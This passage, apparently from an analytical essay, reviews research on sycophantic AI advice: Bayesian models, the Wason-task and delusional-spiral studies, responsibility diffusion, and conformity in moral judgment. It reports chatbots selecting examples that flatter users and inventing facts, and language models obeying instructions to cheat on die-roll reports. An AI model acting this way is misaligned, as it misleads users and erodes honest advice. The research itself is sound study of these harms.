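Now suppose the advisor is an AI that agrees automatically in 80% of cases and judges independently, with the same 70% accuracy, in the rest. If she is right, it agrees with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. If she is wrong, it agrees with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. The ratio is 1.09, so her confidence should rise only from 70% to about 72%. If she mistakes this AI for an independent advisor, she will be 84% sure, which is almost 13 points too high.

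| Share of cases with automatic agreement | P(agree if right) | P(agree if wrong) | Ratio | Confidence she should have after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.33 | 84% |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.44 | 1.73 | 80% |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.65 | 1.31 | 75% |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 1.09 | 72% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 70% |

If an AI agrees automatically in 80% of cases, it disagrees only when it has judged independently, so its disagreement deserves as much weight as an independent advisor's. In this example, disagreement should lower her confidence to 50%, but she would see it in only about 8% of cases, compared with 42% for the independent advisor. Over many questions, a user who trusted the AI as if it were independent would be 82% confident on average but right 70% of the time.

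The error grows if she asks again. If the AI agrees three times and she counts each reply as a new opinion, her confidence will rise from 70% to 84%, then 93%, then 97%. But if the AI was always going to repeat its first reply, she should still be only about 72% sure after the third.

The calculation assumes that the user and the independent advisor make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same clues, like the ones about Sydney, even an honest advisor's agreement is weaker evidence. Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. With four options and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, an independent advisor would agree with a wrong answer only 10% of the time, and agreement would justify 94% confidence.

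People can learn roughly how much to trust agreement if they find out who was right. In *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016) had 16 pairs of men look at two brief displays and say which one contained a pattern with higher contrast than the rest. The software held each man's accuracy at about 70%, as in the worked example. The men bet up to £1 on their own answer and then, after comparing answers, up to £1 on a joint one. On most trials they then learned the correct answer. Agreement raised their bets more than disagreement lowered them, which was reasonable because their accuracy also rose more with agreement than it fell with disagreement.

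On some trials, however, the experimenters showed no higher-contrast pattern, without telling the men. Agreement on these trials was coincidence, but it raised the bets about as much as it did when one pattern did have higher contrast. The men had learned that agreement was usually informative and treated it that way even when it wasn't. People who are used to asking friends and colleagues might do the same with an agreeable AI.

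People seem to need to find out who was right before they adjust their trust in an AI. In the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their trust over repeated conversations only when the experimenters showed them the correct answers. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong on every previous question was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Few people get such feedback on everyday questions.

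Users could instead check replies for themselves. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) uses an economic model to show that sycophancy can result when users check surprising answers more often than unsurprising ones. These users catch an AI's errors less often when it tells them what they expect. Users who expect flattery may also discount it, but to discount it by the right amount, they need some idea of how often the AI would have agreed whether or not they were right.

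### Examples chosen to suit the user

Besides agreeing, an AI can offer examples, studies or arguments, which look like new information even when the AI has picked them to fit what the user said. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out how this selection affects a user who reasons perfectly but doesn't know how the AI picks its examples.

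The user starts with some data, *d*₀, and considers several hypotheses. Each hypothesis *h* has a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀), meaning how likely it is given the data. She picks one, *h*\*, with a chance equal to its probability, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot gives her an example, *d*₁, and she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

(The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". She rescales the results so that they add up to 1.)

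An unbiased chatbot ignores *h*\* and takes its example from the real world. As such examples accumulate, the hypothesis that predicts them best wins, which will be the true one if she is considering it. A sycophantic chatbot takes its example from *p*(*d* | *h*\*) instead, so it shows her the kind of thing she would expect to see if *h*\* were true. She treats this as evidence about the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that her beliefs then go nowhere on average:

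average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

The average is over the hypotheses she might have named and the examples she might have received. The result holds because the examples arrive with exactly the probabilities her existing beliefs predict. The truth doesn't affect which examples she receives, so it can't affect her beliefs.

Users can make no progress on average and still become more certain. Suppose they see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to guess the rule behind them. They give a 60% chance to "even numbers rising by two" and a 40% chance to "any even numbers", which is the true rule. Suppose also that a tenth of the examples that fit the true rule rise by two.

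With a sycophantic chatbot, the 60% of users who name the wrong rule, "rising by two", see an example like 8-10-12. So do a tenth of the users who name "any even numbers", which brings the total to 64%. By Bayes' rule, these users' confidence in the wrong rule rises from 60% to 94% (0.6 / 0.64). The other 36% see an example like 2-8-14 and reject the wrong rule completely. The average belief in the wrong rule stays at 60% (0.64 × 94%), but almost two thirds of users are now nearly certain of it. With an unbiased chatbot, only 10% of users would have seen an example that rises by two, and the average belief in the wrong rule would have fallen to 9%.

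A user who keeps naming the same hypothesis becomes more certain with each example the chatbot gives, because each one fits the hypothesis and she counts it as new evidence. This happens even if she isn't biased in her own favor. Her only mistake is believing the chatbot picks its examples impartially.

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with a task of this kind. The psychologist Peter Wason had devised it in 1960 to study how people test their ideas. Wason's participants proposed their own number triples and mostly chose ones that fit their guess. Batista and Griffiths had an AI provide the triples. They recruited 557 people online, who saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be correct, from 0 to 100. The AI then gave them another triple, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in total. The true rule was that all three numbers were even.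 The AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, followed different instructions in five groups:

| Group | Triples the AI gave | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Fit the true rule but not the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Its own choice, with enthusiastic praise for the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Fit both the true rule and the participant's guess | 8.4% |
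| Default | Its own choice, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

People given random triples found the rule five times as often as people with the default AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But between the first and third rounds, confidence fell by 56.8 points in the random group and rose by 5.4 in the default group. Over the same rounds, it rose by 9.5 points in the confirming group and fell by 20.6 in the disconfirming group. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points in the confirming group and fell by 15.8 in the disconfirming group.

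Several comparisons between groups were inconclusive. The confirming group found the rule less often than the disconfirming group (8.4% against 14.1%), as Batista and Griffiths had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14). The default group did significantly worse than the disconfirming group only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction (*p* = 0.043). The usual two-sided range of plausible differences just included zero.

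The default and confirming groups didn't differ significantly in discovery or confidence. Batista and Griffiths take this to mean that the default AI behaves like one told to confirm people's guesses. They also found the groups' discovery rates equivalent, but their test allowed a difference of almost 12 percentage points, twice the default group's discovery rate. I trust the comparison with random triples more, though Batista and Griffiths treated it as exploratory.

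Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1% of the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. People who were lost and frustrated may have been more likely to leave, which would make the random triples look better than they were. But this can't account for the main result. If the same 16.1% were missing from the discovery count and all of them had failed, the random group's discovery rate would drop to about 25%, still four times the default group's. If their confidence hadn't changed at all, the group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points instead of 57.

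A drop in confidence was also the right response for most people in the random group, since 70% of them still had the wrong rule at the end. But people rated their confidence in whatever rule they held at the time, so a change between rounds can reflect a switch to a new rule as well as new doubts about the old one.

In the agreeable group, the AI flattered people but had no instructions about which triples to give. More people found the rule in this group than in the default group, though Batista and Griffiths didn't report a test of that difference. This suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the praise. A user might notice praise and discount it, but she would have no reason to suspect a triple like 8-10-12. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a default chatbot selected arguments in a similar way. In its first replies to people who had revealed which way they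 leaned, the chatbot gave more arguments for their side in 24 of 30 tasks and more against it in 2.

### Ideal reasoners who spiral into false beliefs

Three rounds with number triples can't show what happens in a long conversation. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, studied this by simulation. They were trying to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe, within weeks of talking to a chatbot, that he was trapped in a false universe. Their simulated user wants to know whether something is true, for instance whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are, but she starts out at 50%. Each round has four steps:

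1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her beliefs. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, such as headlines from that day's news. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way.
3. The chatbot mentions one fact. In an impartial reply, it picks one at random and reports it correctly. In a sycophantic reply, it says whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up.
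4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reply multiplies or divides her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4). Two misleading replies in a row take her from 50% to 60% and then 69% sure that they are. She is now more likely to say so, which makes a sycophantic chatbot more likely to support the claim again. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she ever becomes 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. To reach 99%, she must receive 12 more replies against the truth than for it, since 99% means odds of 99 to 1 and 1.5¹² is about 130.

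The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. With an always impartial chatbot, spirals were very rare (the step sizes imply a rate below 1%). With a chatbot that was sycophantic in every reply, half of the conversations ended in a spiral. Even sycophancy in 10% of replies raised the rate significantly. To check whether false claims alone were responsible, the researchers simulated a chatbot that made random claims unrelated to the user's opinion. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every level.

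In the simulations, even when every reply is sycophantic, a user is as likely to become certain of the truth as of the falsehood. Which one depends on the opinion she happens to state early on. The simulations therefore don't support the claim in *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, a United Nations University blog post, that the spiral is "structurally guaranteed" by the mathematics.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was a chatbot that never makes anything up but still chooses which of its two facts to mention. Spirals became less common but still increased with sycophancy, because a sycophantic chatbot mentions a fact that supports the user's view whenever it has one. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, each fact has a 40% chance of supporting that claim, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. If more than about 42% of the chatbot's replies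 are sycophantic, a user who keeps stating the false belief will hear more facts for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models respond sycophantically 50% to 70% of the time.

The other remedy was to warn the user. The informed user knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chose its replies, but not how often it was sycophantic. She began by treating every level of sycophancy as equally likely, then estimated the level from the replies while also learning about vaccines. She spiraled much less often than an unwarned user at every level. Her rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50% it fell, because the sycophancy became easy to spot. A chatbot that only chose which true facts to present misled her more often than one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to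 detect.

If a reasoner's assumptions about her source are correct, the chance that the evidence will ever favor a falsehood by 99 to 1 is at most 1 in 99. This limits how often an informed user can become confident in a falsehood. Her average rate across all levels of sycophancy can't be much above 1%, although her rate at a particular level can be higher. The very high rates occur among users who calculate perfectly but wrongly believe that the chatbot is impartial. The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" is true of both kinds of user, but the danger for informed users is small. Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote OpenAI's Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

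They also report that the general pattern doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. For example, a user who starts out more inclined toward the truth spirals less often, but sycophancy still makes spiraling more likely. Some other assumptions matter more.

The chatbot in the simulation has only two facts to choose from, so the chance that at least one supports the false belief is 64%. With ten facts, the chance rises to 99%, and selecting true facts becomes almost as misleading as inventing them, at least for a user who trusts the chatbot. Most real topics involve far more than ten facts, so the simulation probably makes factual accuracy look like a better safeguard than it is.

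The simulation also gives the user no other source of information, which probably exaggerates the risk. Suppose she reads one impartial fact elsewhere for every reply she gets. Even if she keeps stating the false belief, the facts she sees will favor the truth overall, as long as the chatbot is sycophantic in less than about 83% of replies if it sticks to true facts, or about 33% if it invents them. Torres cut ties with his family on his chatbot's advice, which would have removed one outside source of information.

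Chandra and colleagues argue that if even an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, real people must be at least as vulnerable. That would follow if people differed from the ideal only by being more gullible, but people usually give advice too little weight, which would protect them here. A user who gave each reply half the weight it seemed to deserve would need a surplus of 23 misleading replies, instead of 12, to become 99% sure. However, people who like being told they are right may give such replies extra weight. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a later mathematical model that includes users' own biases and their love of flattery. In this model, a user's opinion can settle into either of two states, one of them delusional.

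## How advice spreads responsibility for a decision

After talking with the AI, Ana could feel less obliged to apologize for the lie without being any more confident that it was all right. Responsibility diffusion, the feeling that the decision was partly the AI's, can explain this, while greater confidence can't.

Another party can lighten a person's sense of responsibility in three ways. Ana might share the blame with the AI. If she doesn't ring her brother and he is still hurt a month later, she can tell herself that she asked for advice and followed it. She might use the AI's reply to justify her decision, repeating to her family that the excuse spared his feelings. The decision is still entirely hers, but it looks less bad. Or she might hand over the act itself and let the AI answer her brother's messages, so that if it repeats the lie about her illness, she hasn't typed it herself.

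Sharing the blame and handing over the act both reduce Ana's part in what happened, so both are diffusion of responsibility in the strict sense. A justification makes the act seem less wrong, which is closer to changing her mind about it.

### Sharing the blame

In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) studied why people take advice. They gave people a low, medium or high level of training on a task in which some judgments mattered more than others, then tested them without feedback but with advice available. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because people don't like to reject help completely. Everyone took more advice from advisors with more experience than themselves, as people who want to be accurate should. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments. Harvey and Fischer concluded that these judges seemed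 to be sharing responsibility when a mistake would be serious.

The formula for the best weight of advice gives some support to the idea that people take advice to share responsibility, because it doesn't include how serious an error would be. A judge who cared only about accuracy would therefore have no reason to take more advice just because the stakes were higher. However, she might bother to consider advice carefully only when the stakes are high. Harvey and Fischer inferred the motive from how much advice people took, so their results don't rule out this explanation.

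If advice spreads responsibility for a decision, agreeable advice is useful even when it doesn't improve accuracy. A decision-maker who wants to share the blame if she is wrong is best served by an advisor who agrees with her.

Most of the evidence that people feel less responsible when others are involved comes from experiments on groups. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reviews several of them. In one, groups of two to eight people finished a task and then divided 100 points of responsibility among their members. People in larger groups gave themselves fewer points. Part of the drop is arithmetic, since an equal split gives each person 50 points in a pair and 12.5 in a group of eight. Other experiments used the dictator game, in which one person splits money with another who has no say. In one of these, 26% of people chose the selfish split when they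 decided alone, compared with 65% when two people decided and the selfish split went ahead only if both chose it.

Sharing a decision might also protect people from regret. El Zein and Bahrami (2020), in *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*, tested the idea that people join groups partly for this protection, and found that joining reduced the regret and responsibility individuals felt. El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami (2022), in *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, report that sharing responsibility also weakens the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects.

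Kirchkamp and Strobel tested whether deciding with a computer affects people's sense of responsibility in the same way as deciding with another person. Their 399 participants, mostly students in Jena, played a dictator game with two options. The equal option gave everyone €10, while the unequal option gave whoever was deciding €12 and the recipient €2. Some people decided alone, some with another person, and some with a computer that chose each option as often as people had in an earlier session. When two parties decided, the unequal option took effect only if both chose it. The decision-makers rated their responsibility for the outcome from 0 to 100 before they learned what it was.

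People who decided with another person felt 14 points less responsible than people who decided alone, with a plausible range of 8 to 20 points. People who decided with a computer felt 2 points less responsible than those who decided with another person, but that difference could be chance. Guilt hardly differed between the groups. People with a partner chose the selfish option somewhat more often, which could also be chance. The experiment was too small to rule out moderate effects on guilt or selfish behavior.

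The abstract of a conference version of this study (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017) reports a strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility, but the abstract of the published version, *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019), reports none. The detailed results may reconcile the two, since having a partner clearly mattered but it made little difference whether the partner was a person or a computer.

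Unlike an advisor, however, a partner in this game has a vote. Suppose half of all partners choose the unequal option. A person who also chooses it will harm the recipient only half the time, because her partner's choice will otherwise prevent it. If she feels less responsible, that partly reflects her having less influence. Ana alone decides whether to ring her brother and apologise, whatever her AI advises, so her sense of responsibility should fall by less than it would with a partner who could overrule her.

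The number of options people have also seems to affect how responsible they feel. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw an automated system with the help of decision support. Participants felt less responsible when the support left them one action to select than when it left them two, four or six. Ana keeps all her options, but she may feel that she has fewer if the AI mentions only one.

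### Blame from other people

Ana may care more about what her family will think than about her own conscience. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) measured how harshly people punish someone who acted on advice. First, 60 people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while 40 went to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some had read advice in favor of one option, from either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Then 633 Americans judged the choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point took three from the person they were judging.

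Punishers spent an average of 5.4 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice, 4.3 when the person had followed selfish advice, and 6.1 when the person had ignored generous advice. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made no difference. The punishers knew which option the advice had favored but never read the advice itself, so good arguments can't explain their leniency toward people who followed selfish advice.

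By this measure, someone who wants to act selfishly is about 20% better off with an advisor who agrees and 13% worse off with one who objects, compared with having no advisor. This gives such a person a reason, besides the pleasure of agreement, to consult an agreeable AI and avoid an honest one. The protection is limited, though, because people still spent more than twice as much on punishing a selfish choice that followed advice as on a generous choice. They might also be less forgiving if they knew the person had picked an advisor who always agrees.

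The same people divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the advisor on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the advisor's). When someone had followed selfish advice, the advisor's share was 38 if it was a person and 36 if it was an AI. When someone had ignored generous advice and acted selfishly, the advisor's share was only about 16. People apparently assign an advisor much of the blame only when the decision-maker follows the advice. Users will nearly always follow an agreeable AI's advice, because it recommends what they were going to do anyway.

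### Advice as a justification

The best evidence on justification comes from *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), an experiment on lying in which 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result. They could earn £0.50 for reporting a one and £3 for reporting a six, though only a tenth of them, chosen at random, were paid. Nobody could check an individual roll, but honest reports would average 3.5, so the experimenters could estimate how much a group had lied.

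Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged them either to be honest or to report a high number. People had written some of the texts, and GPT-J, a small language model trained on those texts, had produced the rest. The results for participants who didn't know which kind they were reading were as follows:

| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
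| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| Honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| Honest, from the AI | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |
| Dishonest, from the AI | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| *If everyone were honest* | *3.50* | *16.7%* |

Dishonest advice increased lying, but honest advice didn't reduce it. The differences between human and AI advice could be due to chance. Telling people where the advice came from made almost no difference. With dishonest AI advice, the average report was 4.61 when people knew the source and 4.59 when they didn't.

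Leib and colleagues think that advice to lie gave people an excuse for something they already wanted to do, and a sign that others would find it acceptable. Their survey afterwards fits this explanation. Among people who knew the source of the advice, those who had read dishonest advice rated lying as more justifiable than those who had read honest advice (41 versus 28 on a 100-point scale).

People who had read dishonest advice found lying easier to defend, but they didn't hold the advisor more responsible for what they reported. Participants divided responsibility for their report between themselves and their advisor, and on average assigned 28 points out of 100 to an AI advisor and 27 to a human one. The type of advice made little difference. Among people who didn't know the source, the advisor's share was 26 after dishonest AI advice and 24 after honest AI advice.

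This is a fairly good reason to treat justification and shared blame separately, but the measures have limits. The group without advice skipped the responsibility question because they had no advisor to share responsibility with, so the experiment can't show whether having any advisor at all makes people feel less responsible. Everyone also answered after reporting their roll, and someone who has just lied for money has a motive to call lying justifiable, so that rating may partly be a result of the lie. Even at face value, the ratings explain only part of the effect of dishonest advice, which fell from an estimated 0.59 to 0.40 of a point on the die when Leib and colleagues accounted for people's views on norms, justifiability and responsibility. The responsibility rating didn't help to predict what people reported.

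The guilt ratings are harder to interpret. On a 100-point scale, people with dishonest advice averaged 11 and people without advice averaged 8, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with dishonest advice should have felt less guilty if a justification eases the conscience, but they had also lied more. Their average report was more than twice as far above 3.5 as that of people without advice, while their guilt was only about a third higher. The advice may have reduced the guilt they felt for a given amount of lying, or guilt may not rise in proportion to lying. More surprisingly, people who read honest advice lied about as much as people without advice but felt only half as guilty (4 points).

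The dishonest advice favored the option that tempted many of these participants, much as the AI's reply favored the easier option for Ana. But none of the participants had told the advisor what they wanted to do, so the advice wasn't agreement in the way an AI siding with a user is.

### Handing over the act

People seem to behave much worse when they can have a machine do the lying. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a similar die task, in which 597 people earned between one and six US cents for each of ten rolls. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. The others had to instruct a program to report for them, and how they did so made a great difference:

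- When they wrote a rule for each number on the die, such as "if it's a two, report a six", about 75% were honest.
- When they chose example data to train the program, about 50% were.
- When they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% were.

Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars. Someone who turns a dial toward profit gets the lies told without spelling them out. This explanation fits the order of the results, but it doesn't explain why writing rules lowered honesty by 20 percentage points, which the researchers hadn't expected. A person who writes "if it's a two, report a six" has spelled out the lie. Perhaps handing over the act makes lying easier even when the instruction is explicit.

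In a second experiment with 801 people, those assigned to a program could use it or report for themselves. About half used it, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

Instructions in ordinary language, which Ana would give an AI, had smaller effects. When 390 people wrote instructions for an agent, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as with the written rules. Köbis and colleagues found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. The agents' behavior differed more. Many human agents refused to cheat fully, even though obeying would have earned them more. The language models mostly obeyed, in 79% of cases for Llama 3.3 and 98% for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may behave differently.

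These numbers don't apply to advice, because a person who takes advice still has to act. The dial had its effect because it hid the lie, but the AI mentions the lie and defends it in its reply to Ana. She also reads the reply before she decides, while the people who delegated gave their instructions without seeing which false numbers the program would report. The high rates of obedience are also for machines following people's instructions, while advice raises the question of whether people follow machines.

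Ana's situation would be closer to these experiments if she told an AI agent to "smooth things over" with her brother. Like the dial, that instruction sets a goal without specifying a method, so the agent might make up a fever to achieve it.

### Whether a machine can take the blame

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people saw even basic AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, although they also strongly regarded the assistants as tools, which might feel pointless to blame. But active assistants received more credit than blame, which makes them less useful to someone who wants to pass on blame. Leib and colleagues cite a finding that experienced managers who want to share responsibility prefer a human advisor to an algorithm.

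The strongest evidence against diffusion of responsibility onto AI comes from *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). In four studies, about 1,800 participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with a human or AI teammate. Something went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, but the story didn't show which of the two had caused it. Participants held the employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI, even when they imagined being the employee. The researchers attribute this to perceived autonomy: people think an AI works within limits set by others, so they see the human as the one who could have acted differently.

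The studies that compare human and AI partners all use 100-point scales, so their results can go side by side, although the questions differed:

| Study | Situation | Who judged | Extra responsibility left with the person when the other party was an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchkamp and Strobel | Splitting money with a partner | The decision-makers | −2 (could be chance) |
| Leib and colleagues | Reporting a die roll after advice | The decision-makers | −1 (could be chance) |
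| Leib and colleagues | Selfish choice that followed advice | Other people | +2 |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Imagined mistake at a bank | Participants imagining themselves or someone else | +7 to +14 |

When people judged a decision they had actually made, it hardly mattered whether the other party was an AI. The large differences come from imagined cases, which Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister (they didn't publish their plans before collecting the data). They also compared AI teammates only with human ones, so their participants may have felt more responsible than they would have with a human colleague, but still less responsible than if they had worked alone. People can probably shift some of the blame to an AI, but at most about as much as they could to a person.

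### What diffusion predicts that confidence does not

Both rising confidence and responsibility diffusion could stop Ana from ringing her brother. A simple formula shows how they differ:

felt duty to make amends = how wrong the act seems × how far it seems to be one's own

Both factors run from 0 to 1. The formula is only an illustration, and real people may combine the two differently. Suppose Ana first thinks that the lie was fairly wrong (0.6) and that putting it right is entirely up to her (1), so her felt duty is 0.6. If the AI persuades her that the lie was less wrong (0.4), her felt duty falls to 0.4. If the AI instead makes her feel a third less responsible, the wrongness stays at 0.6, but her felt duty still falls to 0.4 (0.6 × 0.67). She is equally unlikely to apologize in either case, but only persuasion would change her answer if someone asked whether she had been wrong.

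Greater confidence alone should make people act more consistently on what they believe. Someone who becomes surer that she was right should feel less need to make amends, and someone who becomes surer that she was wrong should feel more. With diffusion of responsibility, however, a person can remain convinced that she behaved badly and still feel less obliged to do anything about it.

The two effects should also differ when Ana judges other people. If the AI has convinced her that a lie like hers is harmless, she should be more forgiving of a friend who tells one. If it has only taken some of the responsibility off her, she has no reason to judge the friend any differently.

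Timing also affects whether responsibility can be shared. Ana had already lied when she opened the chat, so the AI can't easily share responsibility for the lie, only for what she does next, such as not apologizing. Diffusion therefore predicts that she will feel as responsible as ever for the lie but less responsible for not apologizing. Someone who asks the AI before lying could share responsibility with it for both. Confidence, however, can rise even about something a person did years ago.

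The two effects might even work against each other, because the surer Ana is that she reached the right conclusion by herself, the less she will feel that the AI shares responsibility for it. In interviews for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a participant who had read an AI's reasoning about a moral decision described it as clarifying and "something of a hint", but also said "I felt that the authorship was mine". One person's account can't show how common this feeling is.

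No published experiment seems to have separated diffusion of responsibility from persuasion or greater confidence after an AI agreed with someone about their own conduct. Cheng and colleagues found that an agreeable AI made people feel more in the right and less inclined to repair the conflict. Persuasion or greater confidence could explain both changes without any diffusion. Diffusion might still account for part of the drop in willingness to repair, and researchers could start to test this by comparing people who feel equally in the right. But that comparison could mislead, because someone who feels that a decision wasn't really hers may rate herself as more in the right for that reason. Apology letters written after AI advice have a similar problem, since either cause could make an apology half-hearted.

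The die-rolling experiment provides the closest evidence, because Leib and colleagues asked separately whether lying was justifiable and who was responsible. Advice to lie changed people's views on justifiability but not on responsibility. If agreeable AI works the same way, Ana is more likely to decide that the lie was defensible than that the AI is partly to blame for her silence.

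## Whether findings about facts carry over to moral questions

Asking whether Ana wronged her brother differs from asking how far London is from Rome in three ways that could change how advice works. Nobody can look up the answer, Ana would like a particular one, and her advisor has heard only her side.

### What is different about a question like Ana's

People will probably rely on advice more when a question has no agreed answer, because they already give advice more weight on hard tasks and they can't find out who was right. On factual questions, people who used an AI that was always wrong adjusted their trust in it only if they saw the correct answers, and nobody can show Ana the correct answer about her lie. But if she thinks that right and wrong are a matter of opinion, she can't treat an AI's agreement as evidence that her answer is correct, so her confidence should rise less than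 it would with a fact.

Taste is another area without a single correct answer. In the four studies of music choices in *Receiving advice on matters of taste* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2011), people were strongly drawn to advisors who resembled them, and those with more discriminating taste preferred one similar advisor's opinion to the majority's. This makes sense for music, because someone who has liked the same songs as a listener can help predict whether that listener will like the next one. But whether someone wronged their brother doesn't depend on their taste, and an advisor who resembles them may share their blind spots. If people choose moral advisors the same way, an agreeable AI will seem unusually good to them, since every reply that matches their view makes it look more like them, though this last step is a guess.

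Most people want to think well of themselves, but they have no stake in a fact such as the distance from London to Rome. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), 79% of participants considered themselves more ethical than the other participants. A reply that clears such people of wrongdoing should therefore influence them more than the same reply about a fact, and a reply that blames them should influence them less. The die-rolling experiment fits this pattern, since advice to lie increased lying and advice to be honest didn't reduce it, although participants there were tempted by money rather than by the wish to think well of themselves.

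An AI's agreement should count for less when it has heard only one side. Suppose Ana describes a dispute with her brother to an AI that never flatters anyone. It would side with her 95% of the time if she was in the right, but also 80% of the time if she was in the wrong, because it hears only her account. If she was 60% sure beforehand that she was in the right, its agreement should raise her confidence to only 64%. If the AI had also heard from her brother, and would therefore side with her only 30% of the time when she was wrong, its agreement should raise her confidence to 83%.

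People often fail to allow for how the information they see was selected. In experiments, they became more confident after seeing opinions close to their own, even though they were told that the opinions had been picked for that reason. The one-sidedness of an agreeable AI's information will therefore probably do little to weaken the AI's effect on confidence, even though it makes that confidence less justified.

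### Moral judgments under social pressure

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch had actors give obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines, and participants went along with them in about a third of trials. Kundu and Cummins (2013) repeated the procedure with moral dilemmas and found that the group influenced judgments of both permissible and impermissible acts. Their experiment had only 33 students, but *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists the effect as strong.

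Later experiments found weaker or less consistent effects. In *Online Moral Conformity* (Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn, 2023), 120 adults judged dilemmas over Zoom, either alone or after four actors had all given the unpopular answer. The actors changed people's judgments on about half of the dilemmas.

Bostyn and Roets (2017), in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, showed participants invented statistics about how most people had answered, rather than using actors. Their dilemmas set a moral rule, such as not killing, against a better overall outcome. Participants conformed to majorities that favored the rule but not to majorities that favored the outcome. Hennig and Rebholz, in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, point out that Bostyn and Roets recorded only the judgments participants made after seeing the statistics. Hennig and Rebholz therefore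 re-examined the effect with a judge-advisor design, which also records a first answer.

Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, did collect participants' first answers. In the first study, 103 students privately judged whether people in 20 short stories were mainly good or mainly bad. In a later laboratory session, three actors contradicted each of those judgments, and the students changed 43% of them. In a second study, in virtual reality, the rate was 28%, and it made no difference whether participants believed that people or an AI controlled the other avatars. The 43% probably overstates conformity. The stories were deliberately ambiguous, so students might have changed some answers anyway, and any change brought them into line with the actors.

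Conformity experiments could exaggerate what an AI can do, because some people go along with a group just to avoid standing out, and Ana is alone with her phone. According to Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, one team found conformity when people answered aloud in a group but not when they read the others' answers on a screen. But *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, by Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory, did find conformity online. These experiments could also understate the effect of advice. *Advice taking vs. combining opinions*, by Milyavsky and Gvili, found in six experiments with 3,411 people that they gave the same estimate more weight as advice than as someone's opinion.

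### Whether moral conviction resists influence

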